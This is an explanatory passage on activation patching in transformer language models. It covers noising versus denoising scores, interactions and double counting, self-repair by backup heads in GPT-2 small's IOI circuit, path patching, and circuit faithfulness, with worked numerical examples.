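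All these figures are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the average effect, so a single pair could give a very different percentage in either direction.

### Is one direction the true one?

One could argue for preferring denoising because its score is the component's real contribution, while noising mixes the interaction into it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the denoising effect travels only along paths through the component, since everything that bypasses the component stays at its corrupted value. The noising effect contains the same quantity plus the interaction.

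However, the interaction is missing from the denoising score only because the corrupted run is the starting point. Suppose the researcher exchanges the labels and calls the corrupted prompt clean. The old noising experiment is now a denoising experiment. Its effect and the total gap both change sign, so the normalized score stays the same:

(noised − clean) / (corrupted − clean) = (clean − noised) / (clean − corrupted)

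The 8 percent for head 9.9 would then be the "pure" score, and the 70 percent would contain the interaction. When the two prompts differ only in which name is repeated, both are ordinary IOI sentences, and nothing in the model determines which one is "clean".

Leaving out the interaction can also hide components that the behaviour depends on, so the direction of the patch partly determines which circuit a researcher finds. The 26 heads with the highest noising effects include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads of the IOI circuit, but the 26 with the highest denoising effects include only one of the nine, head 5.5. Noising also understates some heads. Four of the backup name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising effect but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

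### When do the two directions agree?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed rank correlations between the denoising and noising effects to see how often the direction changes the ranking of heads. A rank correlation is 1 if both directions put the heads in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
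| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small differ only in their corrupted prompts, but the correlation falls from 0.919 in one to 0.509 in the other.

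Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high values to the similarity of the prompts. In the subject-verb task, the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, so the activations change little and the bound on the interaction is small. They explain an earlier result by Vig and colleagues (2020) the same way. Vig and colleagues swapped a single pronoun, found nearly equal effects in the two directions, and built their framework on the assumption of no interaction.

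The number of changed words does not reliably predict this similarity. In the year task, the corruption replaces only the last two digits of the first year, yet the correlation is close to that for IOI with three new names.

A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order may be mostly noise, so it could be low even if the important heads agreed. For IOI with unrelated names, however, the important heads do disagree. The top head for denoising ranks twelfth for noising, and the top head for noising ranks 133rd for denoising.

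Choosing similar prompts makes the scores from the two directions more alike, but it also limits what patching can detect. When the corruption only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the model detects the repetition in much the same way in both runs, and this step contributes little to the total gap. With noising, all four induction heads then rank outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what individual components track, and a wide range of changes for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

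## Why can scores add up to too much even in a linear model?

When one component feeds another, patching the first also changes the second. Both scores therefore include the effect the first has through the second, so their sum counts that effect twice, even when every step is linear.

In the simplest case, component A copies the input, component B copies A, and the output copies B. The input is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, so the output gap between the runs is 1. Denoising A sets it to 1, which changes B and then the output to 1. Denoising B also raises the output to 1. Each component therefore scores 100 percent, and the scores sum to 200 percent, even though patching both components restores no more than patching either one. Noising also gives each component 100 percent. The scores of five components in such a chain would sum to 500 percent.

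The interaction between A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, even though the model never multiplies A and B together. The interaction arises because a patch overwrites a component's output instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Patching A already makes B clean, so patching B as well changes nothing.

A researcher who only denoises could mistake this chain for an OR gate, and one who only noises could mistake it for an AND gate. Unlike either gate, the chain scores 200 percent in both directions.

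### A linear example with a residual stream

In a transformer, components also read the input directly and write directly to the output. A small linear model with two components has the same layout:

h1 = x

h2 = x + h1

output = x + h1 + h2

Let x be 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. In the clean run, h1 is 1, h2 is 2, and the output is 4, so the total gap is 4.

| Patch | x | h1 | h2 | Output | Score |
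|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Denoise h2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Denoise both | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Noise h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Noise h2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Noise both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% |

Patching h1 and h2 together recovers only 75 percent of the gap, even though their separate scores sum to 100 percent in either direction and so seem to account for all of it.

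The input reaches the output by four paths, and each contributes 1 to the total of 4. One path goes straight to the output, one goes through h1 only, one through h2 only, and one through h1 and then h2. Each component's score covers the two paths that pass through it. The scores therefore count the path through both components twice and leave out the direct path. These two errors happen to be the same size, so they cancel when the scores are added.

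With arbitrary weights, the model becomes

h1 = a·x

h2 = b·x + c·h1

output = d·x + e·h1 + f·h2

The effects of the patches are then

h1 alone: ae + acf

h2 alone: bf + acf

both together: ae + bf + acf

The interaction is −acf, the negative of the contribution from the path through both components. The total gap is d + ae + bf + acf, so the separate scores sum to 100 percent only if d equals acf. If the other weights stay at 1, the scores sum to 133 percent when the direct path is removed (d = 0) and to 50 percent when it is strengthened to d = 5.

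The double counting grows with depth. Suppose each component reads the whole residual stream and adds a copy of it, as h1 and h2 do. Each new component doubles the number of paths, and each component lies on half of them. Every component therefore scores 50 percent, so the scores of 12 components sum to 600 percent.

### Agreement between noising and denoising

Every score in the table is the same for noising as for denoising, because a component's effect in a linear model does not depend on what the rest of the residual stream carries. The interaction between the component and the rest is therefore zero, but the interaction between h1 and h2 is still −1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues distinguish these two quantities and call the interaction among components patched together the cross-interaction.

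Agreement between the two directions therefore doesn't show that scores add up across components. The rank correlation between the directions was 0.996 on the subject-verb task, but a researcher would still need to measure the joint effect of heads in different layers before adding up their scores.

### Heatmaps of the residual stream

Researchers often patch the whole residual stream at one token position after one layer, and plot the scores in a grid of layers and positions. In the linear example, the stream is first x, then x + h1, then x + h1 + h2. Replacing it with its clean value at any of these three points restores the clean output of 4, so each score is 100 percent and the three sum to 300 percent.

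The same holds exactly in a real transformer if one patches every position of a layer at once. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, for two prompts of the same length, this patch always closes the total gap because the later layers receive no other input that differs between the runs. Each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small would score 100 percent, so the scores would add up to 1,200 percent.

A single position can also get the same high score at several layers. When the two IOI prompts differ only in the second "John", patching the residual stream at that token before the first layer restores the clean run completely. Patching the last token after the last layer also restores it completely. In between, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 carry information about the repeated name from the second "John" to the last token. The high scores should therefore stay at the second "John" for about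 seven layers and then move to the last token. Adding those scores counts the same information about seven times, because it stays in the residual stream until a head reads it. The layers where the score falls at one position and rises at another are more informative, because they show where the model moved the information.

Positions within one layer do not feed into each other, so their scores can come closer to being shares of the gap. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives an example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word's position at layer 2 moved the output about half as far as patching the whole layer. However, the nonlinear steps in later layers can still make two positions interact.

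### What a late component's score includes

In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the neuron needs both the word "Peace" and the head's copy of "Nobel". When the corrupted prompts consist of random words, denoising the neuron also restores what the head and both words contributed. Denoising the head or either word alone has no effect, because the neuron still lacks its other input.

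If the neuron is all-or-nothing, the denoising scores are 100 percent for the neuron and 0 for the head and each of the two words. These scores sum to 100 percent, even though the circuit also needs the head and both words. Noising any one of the four parts removes the answer, so each noising score is 100 percent and together they sum to 400 percent.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also using corrupted prompts that change only one of the words. If only "Nobel" changes, the neuron receives the "Peace" input in every run, and the circuit behaves like a chain from "Nobel" to the head to the neuron. Each of these three scores 100 percent in both directions. The encoding of "Peace" scores 0 because it is the same in both prompts.

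### Two stages of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit contains a chain of this kind. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads detect the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads pass the signal to the last token. The noising effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues list for the four S-inhibition heads sum to 3.67 logits, about 100 percent of the total gap of 3.68. The effects of the nine heads before them sum to 3.42 logits, or 93 percent. The scores of these 13 heads therefore sum to 193 percent, without counting the name movers. Each stage comes so close to 100 percent partly by luck, because heads within a stage also interact.

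Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for each of the 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads. All 36 interactions were negative, and every 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. They ranged from −0.004 logits for S-inhibition head 7.3 with previous token head 2.2 to −0.503 logits for S-inhibition head 8.6 with induction head 5.5.

For the strongest pair, noising head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 and noising head 5.5 lowers it by 1.082, for a sum of 2.296. Noising both lowers it by 2.296 − 0.503 = 1.793. As shares of the average gap, the scores are 33 and 29 percent, which suggests 62 percent for the pair, but the joint score is 49 percent. Once head 8.6 is corrupted, corrupting head 5.5 as well costs only 0.579 logits, about half of what it costs in the intact model. (In the year-completion task, four of the six pairs among the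 first four MLP layers also have negative interactions.)

Double counting along a chain would produce these signs, but nonlinear steps must also account for part of the pattern. In a linear model, denoising the nine earlier heads would restore as much as noising them removes, but their denoising effects are all between −0.142 and 0.020 logits.

Double counting can make a sum too small as well as too large. The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with both negative name movers. The formula for the linear model also gives a positive sign, because the interaction is minus the contribution of the shared path, and a path that ends in a negative name mover lowers the logit difference. Noising head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 logits and noising negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.249, so the two effects appear to cancel. But noising both lowers it by about 0.6 logits,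 because head 10.7 reduces the logit difference only half as much when head 8.6 is noised.

### What path patching changes

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the patched component's output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their IOI study, limits the patch to a chosen target. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they patched in the head's corrupted output and held the other heads' outputs at their clean-prompt values. The MLP layers could still respond, so this "direct" effect includes paths through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

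Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish two cases. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching shows that A and B matter in both cases, but patching only the path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a head's apparent role. Noising name mover 9.6 in the ordinary way raises the logit difference by 0.473, as if the head were harmful. When Wang and colleagues corrupted only its direct path to the logits, the logit difference fell sharply. The head itself probably pushes the output towards "Mary", but later heads more than compensate when it is noised. Wang and colleagues then found the four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' query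 vectors, which help determine where the name movers attend.

*Direct effects* can also be measured without rerunning the later layers.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by replacing the component's corrupted output with its clean one in the residual stream just before the final layer norm. The rest of the component's total effect is its indirect effect, which passes through later layers.

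In the linear example, h1 has a total effect of 2, half of it direct and half through h2, while the effect of h2 is all direct. The direct effects of x, h1 and h2 are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to the gap of 4 without counting anything twice. However, half of the direct effect of h2 comes from h1. Direct effects assign each part of the output difference to the last component that wrote it, so in the plain chain from A to B, B would get 100 percent and A nothing.

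### What path patching leaves

One can avoid favouring the last component by scoring whole paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths from input to output. They give each path its own copy of the input, so that a researcher can corrupt one path without touching the others. For a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and a residual stream, this gives

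output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

where x0 to x3 are four copies of the same input. If both layers return their input unchanged, this is the linear example again, and each path scores exactly 25 percent.

If f1 is nonlinear, the two paths that enter it can still interact. Suppose f1 computes max(0, input − 1), f0 still returns its input, and x goes from 0 to 1. Then f1 outputs 1 when both x2 and x3 are clean, but 0 when only one is. Separating the paths removes the double counting but not the product term.

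There are also too many paths to score them all. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a path can go through one head in each layer or skip the layer. That makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, even without distinguishing token positions or including the MLP layers. Researchers therefore test sets of paths they have reason to think are important.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such sets on two induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. They guessed which paths mattered for the heads' value, query and key inputs, and replaced the activations on the remaining paths with activations from unrelated text. A score of 100 percent means the replacement did not change the model's loss (its prediction error) on any token, and 0 percent means it did as much damage as corrupting every path through the two heads.

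| Input with replaced paths | Proportion explained | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Query | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Key | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| All three | 28.2% | 71.8% |

The separate losses sum to 134 percent, but replacing the paths into all three inputs together lost only 72 percent. Part of the gap may come from the metric, which averages the absolute change in loss and so would not be additive even in a linear model. The three inputs can also interact, because the same heads combine them.

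## Why can components that matter together score almost nothing alone?

When two components can do the same work, noising one of them changes little because the other still does it. Each component therefore gets a small noising score, and the two scores add up to less than the effect of noising both together. Sometimes both components are always active and either one is enough, as in an OR gate. In other cases, a component changes its output when another is missing, which is called self-repair.

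Self-repair doesn't require a nonlinear step. Suppose component A copies the input, a later component B supplies whatever A has left out, and the output adds the two:

A = x

B = x − A

output = A + B

Let x be 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. In the clean run, A is 1, B is 0, and the output is 1.

| Patch | x | A | B | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
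| Noise B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Noise both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Denoise A | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0% |
| Denoise B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Denoise both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

This is the linear model of the previous section with a weight of −1 from the first component, A, to the second, B, and no direct path. Denoising would find both inputs of an OR gate, but here it finds neither component, because B subtracts whatever the patch restores in A. Patching both together accounts for the whole gap, but each scores 0 alone in both directions.

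### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues first found self-repair in the IOI circuit when they knocked out the three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recount that the eight backup name movers are the heads outside the other groups whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2 percent after the knockout. Wang and colleagues described this choice as arbitrary and found that only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

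McGrath and colleagues studied the same phenomenon in 2023 and called it the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They removed entire layers from a model and tested it on one dataset of factual statements. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, usually on a million tokens.

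Their measure compares two quantities. The first is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. The second is the actual change in that logit when they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. Then

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

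Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of all the models. The repair is usually incomplete, so removing a head still does some damage. It also varies so much between tokens that an average leaves out most of what happens. For some tokens the compensation exceeds the loss, and the model does better without the head. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "the model repairs 70 percent of the direct effect of every late head".

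In their view, incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether a head belongs in it, and a few heads usually have much larger effects than the others, so they still stand out after losing part of their score. A percentage, however, changes with the amount of repair. If the model compensates for 60 percent of a head's contribution on one prompt and 20 percent on another, the noising score is twice as high on the second prompt, even though the head contributes the same amount on both.

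### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the compensation comes from the final layer norm, which involves no backup component at all. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream lowers the layer norm's divisor from S to S′, so everything that remains grows. For a head with nothing but the layer norm after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

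Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. A logit difference of 3 would fall by more, 0.45, because the same rescaling adds only 0.06 to it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm makes up about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they present as a rough indication. Before averaging, they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent, which turns every negative value into 0. They also describe the figure in places as 30 percent of the self-repair, but they divide by the direct effect, which is usually larger.

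Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron compensated for at least 10 percent of a certain head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens.

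Neither mechanism requires a component whose purpose is to stand in for another. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may nevertheless contain many components that can do the same job. They speculate that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects what is still wrong with it, so a later head does a task only if no earlier head has done it. They also warn that an ablation (any replacement or removal of a component's output) can produce activations that no input would cause, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

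### Removing the name movers and their backups together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effects of removing single heads fall short of their joint effect in the IOI circuit. They used zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, on four samples of 96 prompts. The intact model had an average logit difference of 2.57. They removed each head alone, then each group, then both groups together.

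| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together reduces the intact logit difference by 51 percent, while their single effects add up to 26 percent. The joint effect is therefore 1.9 times the sum of the single effects. For random sets of the same size, the ratio was about 1, though Gong and colleagues give no exact figures.

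Within each group, the single effects add up to slightly more than the group's joint effect, so a researcher who tested the groups separately would see no shortfall. The shortfall comes from the interaction between the groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the effect of removing both groups. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 while the name movers are present and 1.02 once they are gone.

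To see what makes up for the name movers, Gong and colleagues calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.519 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.567 | +1.680 |
| 133 other heads | −0.773 | +0.392 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.574 | 2.290 |

The heads do not add up to the model's logit difference because other parts of the model also contribute. The name movers' direct contribution is almost as large as the whole logit difference, yet removing them lowers it by only 11 percent. After the removal, the backups add 1.113 more and the other heads add 1.165 more, so heads that nobody labelled as backups supply about half of the compensation. Gong and colleagues do not break this half down by head, but negative name movers probably supply much of it, since they counteract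 the name movers and so subtract less when the name movers are gone.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups produce the repair, since a change in their direct contribution does not prove that they do. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their intact-model outputs, which lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone. Without the backups' response, losing the name movers would thus lower the logit difference by 0.85 instead of 0.28. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37.

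The backups respond gradually to the loss of the name movers. As Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. It also rose almost in proportion when they reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25 percent. Even the highest of these values understates the backups' combined effect, since eight times 0.102 is 0.82, while removing all eight at once has an effect of 1.02.

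### Why single scores can miss a backup entirely

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are not. Let b be the output of a backup and n the output of an irrelevant component, both 1 in the intact model. The model's output is

output = q + (1 − q)·b

In the intact model q is 1, so the formula gives 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup therefore changes nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula, so its slope and the effect of removing it are also 0. Since the two components also have the same activation, any score that depends only on activation, slope and removal effect must be the same for both. Once the name movers are removed, q is 0 and the output equals b, so removing the backup eliminates the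 entire output, while removing the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

The proof covers scores that a researcher computes for one component at a time in the intact model. These include the effect of removing a component and the estimates that attribution patching derives from slopes. Denoising is not among them, because it starts from the corrupted run. If q and b are both 0 there, restoring b alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so the backup scores 100 percent. (In the model with A and B at the start of this section, denoising fails as well.)

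Other information from the intact model can also reveal backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how strongly they attend to the indirect object from the last token. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers gave 93 percent, while ranking them by the effect of removing each head alone gave only 60 percent. Attention patterns are useful here only because researchers already know what a name mover attends to.

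Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the study its name, needs no such knowledge, but a researcher must first choose a set of components to remove. The method then measures the effect of every other head twice, once with the set present and once without it, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. For a head u and a removed set S,

effect of u without S − effect of u with S = Σ I(R ∪ {u})

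where the sum runs over all non-empty subsets R of S, and I is the interaction defined earlier. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads. The two measurements give their total without measuring any of them separately. Scoring the 141 other heads takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the ordinary one.

On the same scale as before, this ranking scored 94 percent for the documented backups, which made up four of its top eight heads. The score fell to about 40 percent when Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the output, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

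The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests with different prompts and removed sets, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with the amount of repair the head carried. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but removing heads chosen with a slope-based score from the intact model did about as much damage on average. These experiments therefore don't establish that researchers have to remove something first to find the components that matter.

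### Partial overlap in the year-completion task

Single scores can understate active components as well as nearly dormant ones. In the year-completion task, removing MLP 1 and MLP 2 together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The effect of removing MLP 1 was 0.374 in the intact model but 0.590 when MLP 2 had already been removed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared this result with an earlier account of the task by Hanna and colleagues (2023), which describes the first four MLP layers as a chain. Each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Double counting along a chain should make all the interactions negative, and four of the six are. But MLP 2 has a positive interaction with MLP 1 (0.216) and with MLP 3 (0.134), which suggests that it partly duplicates the work of each. Hanna and colleagues did not remove layers in combination,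 so they could not have seen this overlap.

The two opposite errors can occur in the same small set of components. The six pairwise interactions add up to −0.727 because the negative ones outweigh the positive ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not report interactions among three or four layers. If those are ignored, the single effects of all four layers would add up to more than their joint effect, so the total would show double counting and conceal the overlap.

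### Which backups respond to the missing name movers?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the eight backups by noising instead of zero ablation, using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as in their other IOI measurements. The table shows each backup's noising effect in logits, first with the name movers clean and then with all three corrupted. The descriptions come from Wang and colleagues and refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

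| Head | Behaviour | Name movers clean | Name movers corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to Mary and John | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to Mary and John | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
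| 9.7 | Attends to the second John, writes against it | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first John, writes "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

When the name movers stop working, the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble them change by at most 0.02 logits each. Head 10.2, which resembles the name movers less, becomes six times as important, and head 11.2 switches from harming the task to helping it.

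The group still behaves like a backup. The sum of its heads' individual effects rises from 0.45 logits with the name movers clean to 1.51 with them corrupted. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four fifths of this increase, and the four heads that resemble name movers account for a tenth. In the zero-ablation experiment, the corresponding sum rose from 0.37 to 0.82. The backups therefore matter more in both studies when the name movers are missing, but the noising results suggest that the label "backup" fits some of the eight heads much better than others. Gong and colleagues examine only one backup in detail, head 10.6. Its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 under zero ablation, and it is the only one of the four heads resembling name movers whose effect clearly grew under noising.

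Zero ablation removes everything a head writes to the residual stream, including the part that is the same on every prompt, while replacing the head's output with one from another text keeps that part. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on the constant part and because it gave them noisy results. Zero ablation also tends to shrink the residual stream. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, it reduced the layer norm's divisor on every token they tested, while replacement reduced it on 91 percent of them. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their intact values, the backups' effects still kept 81 percent of their growth, so rescaling is not the main reason they grow.

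A noised name mover, by contrast, still writes a name, but one unrelated to the sentence. If some backups respond when no name is written, they would respond to zero ablation but not to noising. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't fit easily with the original discovery. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, which also preserve the information that the head is writing a name, and still selected all eight backups. However, their threshold applied to a head's effect after the knockout, not to how much that effect had grown, so a head that always contributes a little could pass without compensating for another.

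Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with average and resampled activations, and it recovered the documented backups slightly better than with zero ablation. But they took the replacements from ordinary IOI prompts, at any position in the sentence, and did not report joint effects for them, so the figures of 0.67 and 1.30 apply only to zero ablation. Those figures are not normalized patching scores, because the experiment has no corrupted run and therefore no total gap to normalize by. The noising results make a similar shortfall likely under activation patching, but its size is unknown because neither study reports the joint effect of noising all 11 heads.

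## How can a patch recover more than 100 percent, or less than nothing?

Some components push the output towards the right answer and others push it away. If a researcher restores a helpful component while the opposing ones stay corrupted, the output can favor the right answer more strongly than it does in the clean run, and the normalized score then exceeds 100 percent. Restoring a component that pushes the output away from the right answer gives a score below 0.

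A patch can score above 100 percent or below zero even when the components don't interact. Suppose component A adds 5 to the output when it is clean, component B subtracts 1, and both contribute nothing when corrupted. The clean run outputs 4 and the corrupted run outputs 0, so the gap is 4. Denoising A alone gives an output of 5, or 125 percent of the gap, and denoising B alone gives −1, or −25 percent. Noising gives the same two scores. The effects are additive and the scores sum to 100 percent, but neither score can be a share, because a share can't be larger than the whole or less than zero.

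An interaction can also produce overshoot, even if no component is harmful by itself. In the formula αx + βy + γxy, let α = β = 5 and γ = −6. The gap is again 4, and denoising either component alone again gives 5, or 125 percent. Noising either component also leaves an output of 5, 1 more than the clean output, so each noising score is −25 percent. Both models therefore produce a denoising score of 125 percent, but here the researcher can tell them apart by noising.

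In both models, the overshoot reflects how corrupting the rest of the network would change the metric. A component's denoising score and the noising score of everything else sum to 100 percent, so the denoising score exceeds 100 percent exactly when corrupting everything else would raise the metric. It is negative exactly when that corruption would lower the metric by more than the whole gap.

### The negative name movers

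The negative name movers of GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, are components like B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured denoising effects of −1.614 and −0.849 logits for them, which are −44 and −23 percent of the average gap.

The harm these heads do depends on which other heads are corrupted, so a researcher can't subtract it as a fixed amount. Corrupting head 10.7 in the clean run raises the logit difference by 1.25, but corrupting it after all three name movers are corrupted lowers the difference by 0.27, which means the head is then helping. The harm from head 11.10 falls from 0.83 to 0.41 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is corrupted. A negative score also doesn't prove that a head writes against the right answer, since name mover 9.6 has one under noising.

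Opposing components make it hard to judge whether a circuit is complete. Suppose four components contribute +2 each and two contribute −2 each, so the total gap is 4. A circuit with only two of the positive components recovers 4, or 100 percent, although it omits four of the six components. A circuit with all four positive components recovers 8, or 200 percent. Adding the two negative components completes the circuit and lowers the score to 100 percent.

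Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher who finds half the positive components and none of the negative ones may seem to have recovered all of the performance, or more. They call this problem unsolved.

### Why corrupting 26 heads does more damage than corrupting all 144

Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, so the circuit's noising score is 129 percent. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising the circuit lowered the logit difference more than noising all the heads on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts can't explain the result.

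The 118 heads outside the 26 explain it. It can't come from omitting known negative heads, because the 26 include both negative name movers. The table gives the average logit difference for each combination, measured from the corrupted run.

| 26 circuit heads | 118 other heads | Logit difference above the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| unpatched | unpatched | 3.68 |
| unpatched | corrupted | 2.24 |
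| corrupted | unpatched | −1.07 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08 (1.07 in the table because of rounding), so in that case they push the model towards the wrong name.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not say which of these heads are responsible. The effect may occur because the heads still process the clean prompt, in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, whereas the corrupted prompt contains neither name and provides little basis for predicting one over the other.

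The circuit scores 129 percent of the gap and the other heads score 39 percent, which adds up to 168 percent. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52 logits, or −68 percent of the gap, which brings the total back to 100 percent, apart from rounding. Shi and colleagues (2024) had observed a related effect in the connections between components, where knocking out the whole model had less effect than knocking out the IOI circuit.

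### Faithfulness above 100 percent

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduce the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits, and define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

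Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the ablation uses corrupted activations, faithfulness is the normalized score with the circuit in place of the patched run. Faithfulness therefore exceeds 100 percent whenever ablating the components outside the circuit raises the metric, and falls below 0 whenever ablating them lowers it by more than the gap between m(N) and m(∅).

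In the knockout experiment, ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit leaves 2.24 of the 3.68 logits, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 61 percent. But corrupting the circuit itself removes 129 percent of the 3.68 logits, so the 118 other heads would have a faithfulness of −29 percent if they were proposed as the circuit.

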